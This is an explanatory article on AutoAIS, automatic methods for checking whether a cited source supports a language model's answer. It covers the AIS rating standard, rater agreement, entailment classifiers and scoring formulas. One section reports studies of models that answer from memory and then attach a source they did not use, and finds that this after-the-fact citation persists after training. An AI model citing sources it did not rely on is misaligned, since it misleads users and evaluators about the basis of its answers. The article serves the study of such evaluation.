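# AutoAIS: checking whether an answer is supported by its source, and what the extracted evidence adds

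## What checking an answer against its source involves

AutoAIS is a family of automatic methods for checking whether a source text supports what a language model has written. The name joins "automatic" to Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard for human raters. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out that standard, in which a rater reads the answer and the source and decides whether the source fully supports the answer. AutoAIS uses another model in place of the human rater. Researchers use it mainly to score and compare question-answering systems.

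In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison of the Beatles was when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The check takes the question, answer and source and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the answer. Here the verdict is yes. If the system had answered "26", the verdict should be no.

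The paragraph doesn't include an age. To answer yes, a reader has to take "he" to mean Harrison, subtract 1943 from 1968, and notice that a birthday in February falls before November. The number 25 appears only as the day of the month Harrison was born, so a program that only matched words would mistakenly match the age to his birth date.

The text being checked, called the claim, may be a whole answer, one sentence of it or a single fact. Some versions of the check first compute the probability that the source supports the claim, then return yes if it is at least one half. Others also copy passages from the source to justify the verdict.

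Answers need checking against their sources because language models produce fluent statements that the sources do not contain, a well-known failing called hallucination. Giving a model documents to read before it answers does not eliminate the problem. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which such systems added information absent from the documents, ignored the documents altogether, or contradicted them.

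People can catch these errors, but human checking is slow and expensive. In *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022), five trained raters judged each answer against a single paragraph, and the majority vote decided. Because of the cost, the human evaluation was limited to 1,000 questions, or 5,000 judgements per system. Four of the twelve variants of one design have only an automatic score. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, 2024) used whole novels as sources. *Les Misérables* is 732,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) long, and a rater would need to know the book well before judging any answer about it.

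### Entailment

Most of the methods behind AutoAIS come from an older task in language processing called recognising textual entailment, or natural language inference. The task is to accept one text, the premise, and judge another, the hypothesis, in light of it. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined a premise as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the premise.

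Later datasets use three labels. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints examples that share the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog".

- "A woman is on the phone" gets the label *entailment*.
- "A woman is walking her dog" is *neutral*. She may be, but the premise leaves it open.
- "A woman is sleeping" is a *contradiction*.

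An attribution check treats the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The result is "yes" only if the source entails the claim, so neutral and contradiction are both recorded as "no." A user who sees only "no" therefore cannot tell whether the source contradicts the answer or does not address it.

Entailment is directional. In one of the 2005 examples, "Guerrillas killed a peasant" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian", but the reverse fails because many civilians are not peasants. The hypothesis must also be a full statement, which a reply such as "25" is not. The 2005 annotators therefore combined the question and answer into one statement. They used "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a news sentence about "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon" to write the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister". This is why an AutoAIS check usually includes the question alongside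 the answer.

Entailment in this sense is looser than logical consequence. In logic and formal linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. The 2005 task accepted "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" as entailing that Peugeot manufactures cars, though a firm could own a car factory without having built a car yet. Another premise mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The organisers noted that he could have been wounded in the shooting and died in 1994, but they labelled the pair true because their guidelines accepted inferences that were very probable, even if not certain. Guidelines for the following year's challenge, which Poliak reproduces, also allowed common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive.

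Without that allowance, almost no natural text would support any claim, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. But the allowance also makes it less clear which claims count as supported. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and they note that such knowledge varies from person to person. Some disagreements between an automatic check and a human rater will be of this kind, with neither clearly wrong.

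### Support, truth, relevance and cause

A positive result means only that the source supports the answer. The answer could still be false, fail to address the user's question, or have been produced without the source.

An answer can be attributable to its source without being true. Suppose a misprint in the Wikipedia paragraph gave Harrison's birth year as 1940. The answer "28" would then be attributable but false, and the true answer, "25", would not be attributable. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately designed the standard this way and left the quality of the source to other measures. Bohnet and colleagues defended the choice in 2022 on practical grounds. They argued that judging whether a claim is factual is hard for all but the simplest questions, whereas a user who can see the source can decide how far to trust it. This approach is sensible as long as someone does look at the source.

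A supported answer can still be irrelevant. For example, the paragraph fully supports "Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles", but that doesn't answer a question about his age. When Bohnet and colleagues had a model compare pairs of answers about novels in 2024, their instructions listed relevance and accuracy as separate criteria. In practice, relevance and support are harder to separate. If the check includes the question along with the answer, an off-topic answer may not combine with the question into a sensible statement, and the check may reject it for that reason.

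A source can also be about the right subject without supporting the claim, so a high similarity score is poor evidence of support. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested automatic scorers on both relevance and support. In one test, a scorer was given a sentence and had to pick out a passage from the same example, from a pool that also held five passages from other examples with many of the same words. A scorer based on similarity of meaning succeeded 93 per cent of the time, and an entailment model only 59 per cent. The sentences often drew on several passages, so even the right passage might not entail the whole sentence. On short fact-checking claims, entailment-trained models did better, scoring between 0.81 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while scorers without such training scored near 0.6.

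Cause is the subtlest of these. Suppose a model learned the release date of *Wonderwall Music* in training, answers "November 1968" from memory, and then attaches the Wikipedia paragraph as a citation. The paragraph supports the answer, and a support check will rightly accept it, although the paragraph contributed nothing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reserves the word "faithful" for citations that meet both conditions: the document supports the statement, and the model relied on the document in generating it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and answering with their help.)

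Detecting the difference takes an experiment, and *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes one that fits the Harrison case well. The experimenter changes the date throughout the passages, including their titles, to a false one such as November 1971, then runs the model again. If the new answer is 1971, the model used the passages; if it is still 1968, the date came from memory. Cases where the new answer contains both values or neither count as undetermined, and the protocol excludes questions that already contain the value. Even a perfect support check could not tell the difference, because it receives the text of only a single run.

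Training a system to answer correctly does not seem to close the gap either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from, on four datasets each. The rate of after-the-fact citation did not change measurably in eleven of the twelve comparisons and rose by 3 points in the other. This is not very surprising, because the training never rewarded an agent for citing the passage it had based a sentence on.

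### Three uses of one name

The literature uses "AutoAIS" for at least three different things, and scores under the name are not interchangeable.

In its oldest sense, AutoAIS refers to a particular entailment classifier, a model trained on labelled pairs of premise and hypothesis. Gao and colleagues introduced "auto-AIS" in 2022 as a stand-in for human ratings during development, and Bohnet and colleagues adopted it the same year with an 11-billion-parameter classifier built on Google's T5 model. Two papers from 2025 still use the term this way. *LAQuer* computes AutoAIS with that T5 classifier, and *CiteEval* has a group of "AutoAIS-based metrics" that all run on a T5 model of the same size.

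The 2024 work on novels extended the name AutoAIS to a general language model that follows written instructions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the entire book, the question and the answer, and returned yes or no with supporting passages. The same paper also uses the name, with different subscripts, for other raters, including the T5 classifier and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo did not read the book but compared each answer with a reference answer that people had written beforehand, so it and Gemini checked answers against different texts under nearly the same label.

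*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) uses the term most broadly, for any automatic evaluator that judges whether a document fully supports a claim. It studies five evaluators, two commercial models and three open ones. This broad sense is the most convenient for general discussion, as long as it is clear which version is meant wherever a number depends on it. Cost also depends on the version. Ding and colleagues found that a prompted language model was about 100 times as expensive to run as the cheaper automatic scorers.

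### Measuring the check itself

Researchers test a check by running it on claims that people have already rated and counting how often it agrees with them. The invented counts below are for 100 claims, 80 of which human raters found attributable.

| Human rating | Verdict yes | Verdict no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Not attributable | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of attributable claims that the check accepts, here 72/80, or 90 per cent. The *true negative rate* is the share of unattributable claims that it rejects, 12/20, or 60 per cent. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, 75 per cent.

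Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the human rating, would be higher, at 84 per cent. But a check that accepted every claim would score 80 per cent, because most of these claims are attributable. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent, the average of 100 per cent on the attributable claims and 0 per cent on the rest.

Balanced accuracy can also hide differences in the kinds of errors evaluators make. On the ExpertQA dataset, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B, a smaller open model, had the same balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 per cent of the attributable claims and rejected 53 per cent of the unattributable ones, while the two figures were almost reversed for Bespoke-7B. Bespoke-7B is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to stop unsupported statements from reaching readers, and GPT-4 Turbo is better for someone who wants to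 avoid throwing away good answers.

The two rates also determine how far a system's overall score can be from the true figure. In the table, the check accepts 80 claims, exactly the number that are attributable, because its eight wrongful rejections and eight wrongful acceptances cancel out. If the same check, with the same rates, were applied to 100 claims from a worse system, only half of them attributable, it would accept 45 of the attributable claims and 20 of the others. The system would score 65 per cent when the true figure is 50.

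## When a statement counts as attributable

All of these rates are calculated by taking the human rating as correct, so they depend on what the raters were asked. Rashkin and colleagues wrote a formal definition of "attributable" and then a plainer version for raters with no background in linguistics.

### The definition

The definition applies to one sentence, *s*, that a system has produced in a context *c*, which consists of the conversation so far and a time *t*. The sentence is attributable if it meets four conditions.

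1. Along with the sentence, the system supplies *P*, a set of parts of some larger collection *K*.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context, meaning that it is clear what would make it true.
3. Its full meaning in that context, which Rashkin and colleagues call its *explicature*, is a standalone proposition. That is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand knowing only the time.
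4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". Here the explicature takes the place of *s*, and the hearer reads it as of time *t*.

In the George Harrison example, *K* is Wikipedia and *P* is the single paragraph about him. *P* could also be several passages, or part of a database. An answer without a source fails the first condition, even if it is true.

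The term "explicature" comes from pragmatics, the study of how context contributes to meaning. An explicature is a paraphrase that doesn't depend on the earlier conversation but is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence. Formally, let *c* = (*c*ₗ, *t*) be the context, where *c*ₗ is the conversation, and let *c̄* = (ε, *t*) be the same context without the conversation. Then *e* is an explicature of *s* if *e* has the same truth-conditional meaning in *c̄* as *s* has in *c*. Producing an explicature is nearly the same as decontextualization, the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own.

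The Harrison dialogue shows why the step is necessary. The user first asked for the name of Harrison's first solo album, and the system replied that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asked about Harrison's age. A reader can't check "he was 25 years old" alone, since "he" could be anyone, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" still lacks a date. The user's second question supplies one, so the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A reader can compare that with the paragraph and reasonably say "according to the paragraph" in front of it. The bare reply "25 years old" has the same explicature, so short answers are not penalised under the definition.

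Whether a sentence is attributable can depend on when it is said, even if its wording and source stay the same. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition once the reader knows the date. The source paragraph dates his death to November 2001, so the sentence was attributable in December 2021, the date Rashkin and colleagues use, but would not have been in 2010.

Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered the question about his age with "the band was The Beatles", it would be unclear which band the sentence referred to, so it would fail the second condition. "Have you heard that album?" is clear but is a question, so it fails the third. The definition also excludes commands and requests, so it suits factual answers better than chat.

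### How people apply it

Raters work in two stages. They first read the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they can understand all of the answer. They see the source only if they can, and then decide whether it fully supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source kept raters strict at the first stage. People tend to forgive unclear writing, particularly when a document fills in what is missing.

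In the second stage, raters apply a simple version of the "according to" test by asking whether they could accurately put "according to the document" before the answer. The guidelines borrow a standard from journalism, that the source's author should be able to agree with the paraphrase. Raters ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the answer is relevant to the question. They can flag and skip an item if, for example, the text is garbled or the source requires expert knowledge.

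Nine trained, full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, rated 200 outputs per model on four datasets. Five raters judged each item, and the majority decided. QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia contain conversations, CNN/DailyMail contains news articles with summaries, and ToTTo contains tables with one-sentence descriptions. The table gives the percentage of rater pairs that agreed and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

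| Dataset | Interpretable: pairs agreeing | Interpretable: alpha | Supported: pairs agreeing | Supported: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

Agreement on support is fairly high everywhere. Agreement on interpretability varies much more, and is worst for news summaries. (The low alpha for Wizard of Wikipedia is less worrying than it looks. Raters found nearly all of those replies interpretable, so two raters would often agree by chance.)

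These figures measure agreement within one team that trained together, and agreement was lower when the raters were compared with outsiders. Two of the paper's co-authors rated 50 items each from QReCC and CNN/DailyMail and settled their differences by discussion. Individual raters matched this expert rating on whether the source supported the text 78 per cent of the time for QReCC (alpha 0.54) and 86 per cent for the CNN/DailyMail summaries (alpha 0.61). They matched it on whether a summary was interpretable only 60 per cent of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance.

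The experts were usually stricter than the raters. Many of the disagreements on QReCC were about names. In one, the answer named "john mayer" but the relevant passage had only "mayer". The raters accepted the answer and the experts did not. The raters were not consistent, though. When an answer named Ann Veneman and the source had only "she" and "veneman", three of the five raters rejected it.

As a sanity check, Rashkin and colleagues included models that were not given the source document. On QReCC, raters found 25 per cent of the interpretable answers from one such model supported, against 88 per cent for the same model with the document. These scores exclude uninterpretable answers. A small model without task-specific training scored 83 per cent for support, which looks close to the best result, but only 43 per cent of its answers were interpretable. So about 36 per cent of all its answers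 were both interpretable and supported, against 87 per cent for the trained model.

Raters found only 54 per cent of the interpretable human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries attributable, and 16 per cent of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. One summary stated that Blackpool were bottom of their football league, which the article did not mention. The journalist may have assumed that readers of the sports pages knew. The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were free to add their own opinions and experiences, and often did. Text written for another purpose can score low on attribution even when it is well written.

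In the published version of the paper, Rashkin and colleagues also tested three separate changes to the procedure on 200 summaries: removing the interpretability question, replacing yes and no with a five-point scale, and having raters judge each sentence separately. None made a significant difference to agreement with the experts, and the models ranked in the same order each time. But with only 50 expert-rated items to compare against, the test could have detected only a large difference. Judging sentence by sentence took about a minute longer per summary.

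### How much the reader may infer

The fourth condition assumes a generic hearer, but real readers differ in what they know. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to apply the "according to" test strictly, with no assumptions beyond what the text conveys. Taken literally, this instruction would rule out even the Harrison answer. The paragraph mentions "his debut solo album", and a reader connects "his" to Harrison partly by knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. So raters have to make some inferences, and it is hard to decide where to stop.

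The *Lord of the Rings* claim, which adds running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes to get 558, requires more of the reader. The definition allows the addition, along with other reasoning that combines several facts. But the reader must also know which films make up the trilogy and, less obviously, assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, because the source labels only the 178 minutes that way. Rashkin and colleagues present this as a difficult case and don't give a verdict. A rater following the strict instruction should probably judge the claim not attributable, though many film fans would accept it without noticing that they had added anything to the source.

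The worked examples in the guidelines show more clearly which statements count as supported. One table lists the population of Gjilan, a city in Kosovo, by ethnic group. A caption stating that Albanians are the largest group counts as supported, because anyone can see it from the numbers. Another table has unlabelled numbers from an 1825 election in Costa Rica. A caption that calls them "seats" counts as unsupported, even though that is a natural guess.

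A rugby example in the same guidelines is less convincing. The summary said that Saracens had lost to Clermont and that "the sarries pack" contained five English-qualified forwards. The guidelines reject the nickname as unsupported, which fits the strict rule. But the explanation calls it a name for "the opposing team", apparently because its writer didn't know that Sarries is the usual nickname for Saracens. The article does say that the Saracens pack had five English-qualified forwards. The overall "no" was still correct, because the summary also named a stadium that was not in the article.

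Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that the generic hearer ignores differences in raters' cultural background and expertise. In their main example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. People who follow golf know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but to anyone else the summary would seem unsupported.

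VeriGray, a dataset of 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries, has a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for a sentence that does not follow from the document alone but does follow from the document together with outside knowledge. Annotators who use the label have to cite a reliable web page containing the missing fact. About 9 per cent of the sentences got this label. If annotators could only answer yes or no, the answers for these sentences would depend partly on who was rating.

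Agreement among raters isn't enough to decide such cases. In an earlier dataset, all the annotators accepted a summary that referred to the 2014 Booker Prize, although the article said only that it was the prize's 46th year. Ding, Luo and colleagues relabelled the summary as Out-Dependent, because a reader has to look up which year that was.

Rashkin and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They describe the generic hearer as an idealisation and expect real raters to differ in knowledge and strictness. A majority vote among five raters reduces the effect of any one person's knowledge, but not of knowledge that the whole group shares or lacks. The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" also allows a stricter or looser standard. They wrote specific rules for recurring problems, such as whether a surname is enough to identify someone. Otherwise, they let whoever uses the method decide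 how strict to be, and they compare the remaining disagreements to those among journalists or judges.

That is a reasonable position, but it means that two studies can both report AIS scores while using different standards. The extra label exposes this problem but doesn't solve it. Annotators still have to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of the language, which Ding, Luo and colleagues treat as part of understanding any document. It is not obvious whether "George is a man's name" is knowledge of the world or of the language.

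### Partial support, contradictory sources and interpretation

A statement that the source only partly supports is not attributable. In one example for raters, a user asks when the New York subway opened. The source gives only the year, so "1904" is attributable but "late 1904" is not. In another example from the same guidelines, an answer says that six basketball players have each won the All-Star most valuable player award four times. According to the source, two of them have and the other four have won it three times, so the answer is rated not attributable.

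Because raters judge the whole answer at once, longer answers have more chances to fail. If each sentence independently had a 95 per cent chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer would pass 77 per cent of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 36 per cent. This makes comparisons a little unfair to systems that give longer answers. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole answers because rating sentences separately can miss cases where two accurate sentences mislead together, for instance if a summary puts events in the wrong order or a "he" ends up next to the wrong name.

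The definition has no rule for a source that contradicts itself. Suppose the Harrison paragraph gave the album's release as November 1968 in one place and March 1969 in another. He was 25 on the first date and 26 on the second, so each answer would follow from one of the dates. A hearer might affirm both answers, or affirm neither because the paragraph is unreliable. Strict logic can't settle this, because contradictory premises imply every statement, including that he was 60. Ding, Luo and colleagues, who define support as logical implication, removed self-contradictory documents from their data before annotating it, but people who check answers against real documents don't have that option.

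Many apparent contradictions are reports of a disagreement, and the "according to" test handles these well. In one VeriGray article, Turkey says a military jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace, while Russia says the jet was in Syrian airspace. "Russia says the jet was in Syrian airspace" is attributable to that article, but "The jet was in Syrian airspace" is not, unless the article itself presents Russia's account as true.

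Interpretive answers are harder to judge. Suppose a user asks for the theme of a novel and the system answers "the price of ambition". This easily expands to "The theme of the novel is the price of ambition", but it is unclear what would make that sentence true, so it may already fail the second condition. If it passes, the hearer has to affirm "According to the novel, its theme is the price of ambition", which is odd when the book never discusses its own theme.

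The closest example in the guidelines is an answer describing Louis XIV as "a very good person", which counts as an unsupported opinion. By that standard the theme should fail too. This seems too harsh if nearly everyone who has read the book would agree with the answer, and a lower level of confidence would let it pass. The AIS agreement figures can't settle this, because they come from conversations, news articles and tables. A system could make its answer easier to check by naming the events it bases the theme on. Raters could then verify the events, but they would still have to judge whether the events support the theme.

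### What a "no" can mean

A statement gets the same "no" whether the source contradicts it, supports only part of it, or doesn't mention it. Rashkin and colleagues chose yes and no to keep the task simple, and that may be enough for comparing systems, but it is less useful for fixing an answer. If the source contradicts the answer, the correct information is probably in the source. If the source doesn't mention it, the answer may be true but need a different source. If only one detail is unsupported, deleting that detail is enough.

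Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, split the "no" in two. Their framework, AttrScore, has three labels:

- *Attributable*: the source fully supports the answer.
- *Extrapolatory*: the source doesn't contain enough information to confirm the answer.
- *Contradictory*: the answer conflicts with the source.

These correspond closely to entailment, neutral and contradiction, and Yue and colleagues converted entailment datasets into training data in just that way.

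AttrScore has no label for partial support. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had already graded the citations of AI search engines as full, partial or no support. The table applies both schemes to four answers. Yue and colleagues gave the first two AttrScore labels, and the remaining labels and degrees follow from the definitions.

| Answer | Source | AIS rating | AttrScore label | Degree of support |
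|---|---|---|---|---|
| German unemployment was 4.31% in 2020 | It was 3.81% | No | Contradictory | None |
| The highest average US petrol price was $6.34, in California | The national average was $4.865 | No | Extrapolatory | None |
| The New York subway opened in late 1904 | It opened in 1904 | No | Extrapolatory | Partial |
| Six players have each won the award four times | Two have; the other four have won it three times | No | Contradictory | Partial |

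Neither scheme can replace the other. The subway answer needs one word removed and the petrol answer needs a new source, but AttrScore gives them the same label. A scale of degree would group the petrol answer with the unemployment figure, even though the figure's source contradicts it. Partly true claims also caused trouble when Yue and colleagues converted fact-checking data. One health dataset labelled such claims "mixture", and they changed both that label and "unproven" to "extrapolatory".

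The two frameworks differ slightly even on what counts as "attributable". In one AttrScore example, an answer says the moon's average temperature ranges from −298 to 224 degrees Fahrenheit, but omits that the source gives those figures only for the equator and middle latitudes. Yue and colleagues label the answer attributable. Under the AIS instructions, an answer that omits important context is not fully attributable, so a strict rater could reject it.

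Contradictions were also the hardest category for the models of the time. Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4, without worked examples, on 242 items they had labelled by hand, taken from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. GPT-4's F1 scores, out of 100, were 87 on attributable answers, 90 on extrapolatory ones and 45 on contradictory ones. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most items in a category and rarely applies the label wrongly. When models missed a contradiction, they most often labelled the answer attributable. In one case, the answer gave an average salary of $131,930 and the source gave $132,147. GPT-4 labelled the answer attributable because the figures were very close, while the human label was "contradictory".

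## Scoring entailment with a trained classifier

The original AutoAIS uses an entailment classifier, which outputs the probability that a piece of the source entails a claim. Most answers have several sentences and many have several sources, so a further step combines these probabilities into one score. Researchers combine them in different ways, and some answers score 0 per cent with one method and 100 per cent with another.

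### The TRUE classifier

Gao et al. and Bohnet et al. both took their classifier from TRUE, a project by researchers at Google and elsewhere on automatic checks of this kind. It is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a language model that handles every task by turning one text into another. The input is "premise:" and the source text, followed by "hypothesis:" and the claim. In training, the model learned to output "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis and "0" if it doesn't.

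A claim's score is the probability that the model assigns to "1". Bohnet and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to decide whether a claim was attributable, so scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both count as attributable.

The training data came from six public datasets:

- SNLI and MNLI are large general collections of premises and hypotheses.
- SciTail takes its pairs from science questions.
- FEVER has claims that annotators wrote and then checked against Wikipedia.
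- VitaminC comes from factual edits to Wikipedia. Annotators saw a sentence before and after an edit, and wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another the other way round.
- PAWS has pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, which may or may not mean the same thing.

VitaminC and PAWS are useful because a classifier that relies on word matching does badly on them. In one PAWS pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing the drums, and the second swaps their roles. Almost every word matches, but the second sentence does not follow from the first.

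### Why an entailment model

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve automatic methods on eleven datasets in which people had marked whether a text was consistent with its source. The datasets contained summaries (five), dialogue (three), fact-checking claims (two) and paraphrases (one). Each text had one yes-or-no label, which, as with AIS, did not depend on whether the text was true.

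Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a method ranked whole systems in the same order as people did. Such a test gives little information about how often the method is right on a single text, so Honovich and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows averages over nine of the datasets, leaving out two that overlapped with one method's training data.

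| Method | How it works | Average |
|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment classifier | Scores the full text against the full source | 81.5 |
| SummaC | Scores each sentence of the text against each sentence of the source | 81.4 |
| Q² | Generates questions from the text, answers them from the source and compares the answers | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | Uses the probability a language model assigns to the text | 72.2 |
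| Word overlap | Counts shared words | 63.8 |

The top three methods are well ahead of the rest. On the PAWS pairs, word overlap scored 51, barely better than guessing, and the T5 classifier scored 86. Model size also helped, since a smaller T5 trained the same way averaged 76.8.

Entailment scored only slightly better than question answering in these results, and Honovich and colleagues recommended both. Averaging the scores of the top three methods gave 86.0, better than any one of them alone. But an entailment classifier needs only one model, while Q² has to generate questions, answer them and compare the answers. Q² can also miss an error that affects few of its questions. In one example, the source said police had questioned a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, and the summary changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions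 had the same answer in both texts, so the summary scored well.

Some of the apparent errors were probably mistakes by the annotators. Honovich and colleagues reviewed 80 examples that all three leading methods had got wrong and judged the human label to be wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 examples, they found only 10 wrong labels.

AutoAIS uses a newer version of the T5 classifier in the table. Honovich and colleagues trained the version in the table on one dataset, Adversarial NLI. Gao and colleagues later obtained the newer version, which was trained on the six datasets above. Three of those six, FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, are also among the eleven tests, so the newer version would have an unfair advantage on them. The TRUE results are a good reason to choose a large entailment model, but they do not measure the accuracy of the version AutoAIS uses.

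The area-under-the-curve scores don't justify the 0.5 threshold either. A classifier that gave every consistent text 0.4 and every inconsistent one 0.1 would have an area under the curve of 100 per cent but reject everything at a threshold of 0.5. Honovich and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset when they needed yes-or-no verdicts, whereas Bohnet and colleagues used 0.5 throughout.

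### The RARR score

Gao and colleagues needed a score for RARR, a system that searches the web for evidence about a text and edits the text to agree with that evidence. RARR returns the edited text with up to five snippets of evidence, each at most four sentences long. They chose five to keep the evidence short enough for people to read, after checking by hand that five snippets could fully support each of 30 sample texts.

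For a text *y* with *n* sentences and a set of snippets *A*, the score is

score(*y*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σₛ maxₑ NLI(*e*, *s*)

where *s* runs over the sentences, *e* runs over the snippets, and NLI(*e*, *s*) is the classifier's probability that *e* entails *s*. The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Decontextualize each sentence.
3. Run the classifier on every pair of snippet and sentence. Three sentences and five snippets need 15 runs.
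4. Keep the highest probability for each sentence.
5. Average these over the sentences.

In the second step, another T5 model rewrites the sentence. It receives the user's question, the full text and the sentence, and outputs either a new sentence or a code for "unnecessary" or "impossible". Gao and colleagues discarded any rewrite whose length differed from the original's by more than four tokens, presumably to stop the model from adding material. This limit would rule out expanding "he was 25 years old" into the full statement about George Harrison and the release of *Wonderwall Music*, which adds six words. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" would be allowed, but the sentence would still lack a date.

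The cap on snippets also affects the score, because adding a snippet can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high probability to 1 per cent of irrelevant snippets, and these errors are independent. An unsupported sentence then has about a 5 per cent chance of getting a high score with five irrelevant snippets, and about a 63 per cent chance with a hundred.

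### When the evidence is spread out

The running times of the *Lord of the Rings* films show what the maximum misses. Suppose there are three snippets, one per film, each giving that film's running time and stating that it is one of the three in the trilogy. One sentence of the answer gives the length of the first film, and the other gives the total for all three. The probabilities in this table are invented.

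| Sentence | Snippet 1 (178 min) | Snippet 2 (179 min) | Snippet 3 (201 min) | Maximum | Snippets joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* lasts 178 minutes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| The trilogy lasts 558 minutes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The RARR score is the average of 0.97 and 0.05, or 0.51. If the program first joins the snippets into one text, the average is 0.92. A better classifier would not fix the low score, because no single snippet contains more than one of the three numbers. Under the AIS definition, the total is attributable because a source can consist of several passages.

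However, taking the maximum does match the instructions Gao and colleagues gave their raters. They told raters to accept a sentence if "at least one piece of evidence" fully supported it, and to ignore the other evidence while reading each piece. A rater who followed these instructions would also reject the total. The AIS definition doesn't specify how to handle sources that contradict each other, but under these instructions a sentence counts as attributed if one snippet supports it, even if another contradicts it. Taking the maximum has the same effect.

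Joining the snippets has its own risks. The classifier has to find the relevant facts in a longer text and, in this example, add them up. The 0.88 in the table is based on the assumption that it can. Joining may also suggest connections that the sources don't make. In an example from Gao and colleagues' instructions, one snippet describes the South Carolina Gamecocks beating Mississippi State 67–55 for their first national championship, and another gives the dates and venue of the 2017 women's basketball tournament. Neither snippet places the 67–55 game in 2017. A classifier given both as one text might well accept the claim that the Gamecocks won in 2017, which should be rejected under the instructions.

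The TRUE results hint at which approach works better, because SummaC also takes the maximum for each sentence and then averages. SummaC and the classifier that receives the full source have almost the same overall score, but they do well on different data. On two sets of very short news summaries, the full-source classifier scored 78 and 84, and SummaC 71 and 78. On one set of dialogue replies, where the source is usually a sentence or two, SummaC led by 84 to 78. The full-source classifier's lead on the news summaries would make sense if short summaries combine facts from several parts of an article. But the two methods also use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maximum.

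### One question, one passage

Bohnet and colleagues avoided the problem of combining passages by allowing only one. In their task, Attributed Question Answering, a system receives a question and returns a short answer with one Wikipedia paragraph. The classifier takes the paragraph as the premise and the question and answer together as the hypothesis.

Including the question serves the same purpose as decontextualization. It turns the one-word answer "China" into a claim about where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, and the paragraph supports that claim by mentioning the East India Company selling "tea from China" in the American colonies.

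Let *xᵢ* be the *i*-th question and *g*(*xᵢ*) the answer and paragraph that system *g* returns. AutoAIS(*xᵢ*, *g*(*xᵢ*)) is 1 if the classifier's probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Over *n* questions, the system's score is

score(*g*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ AutoAIS(*xᵢ*, *g*(*xᵢ*))

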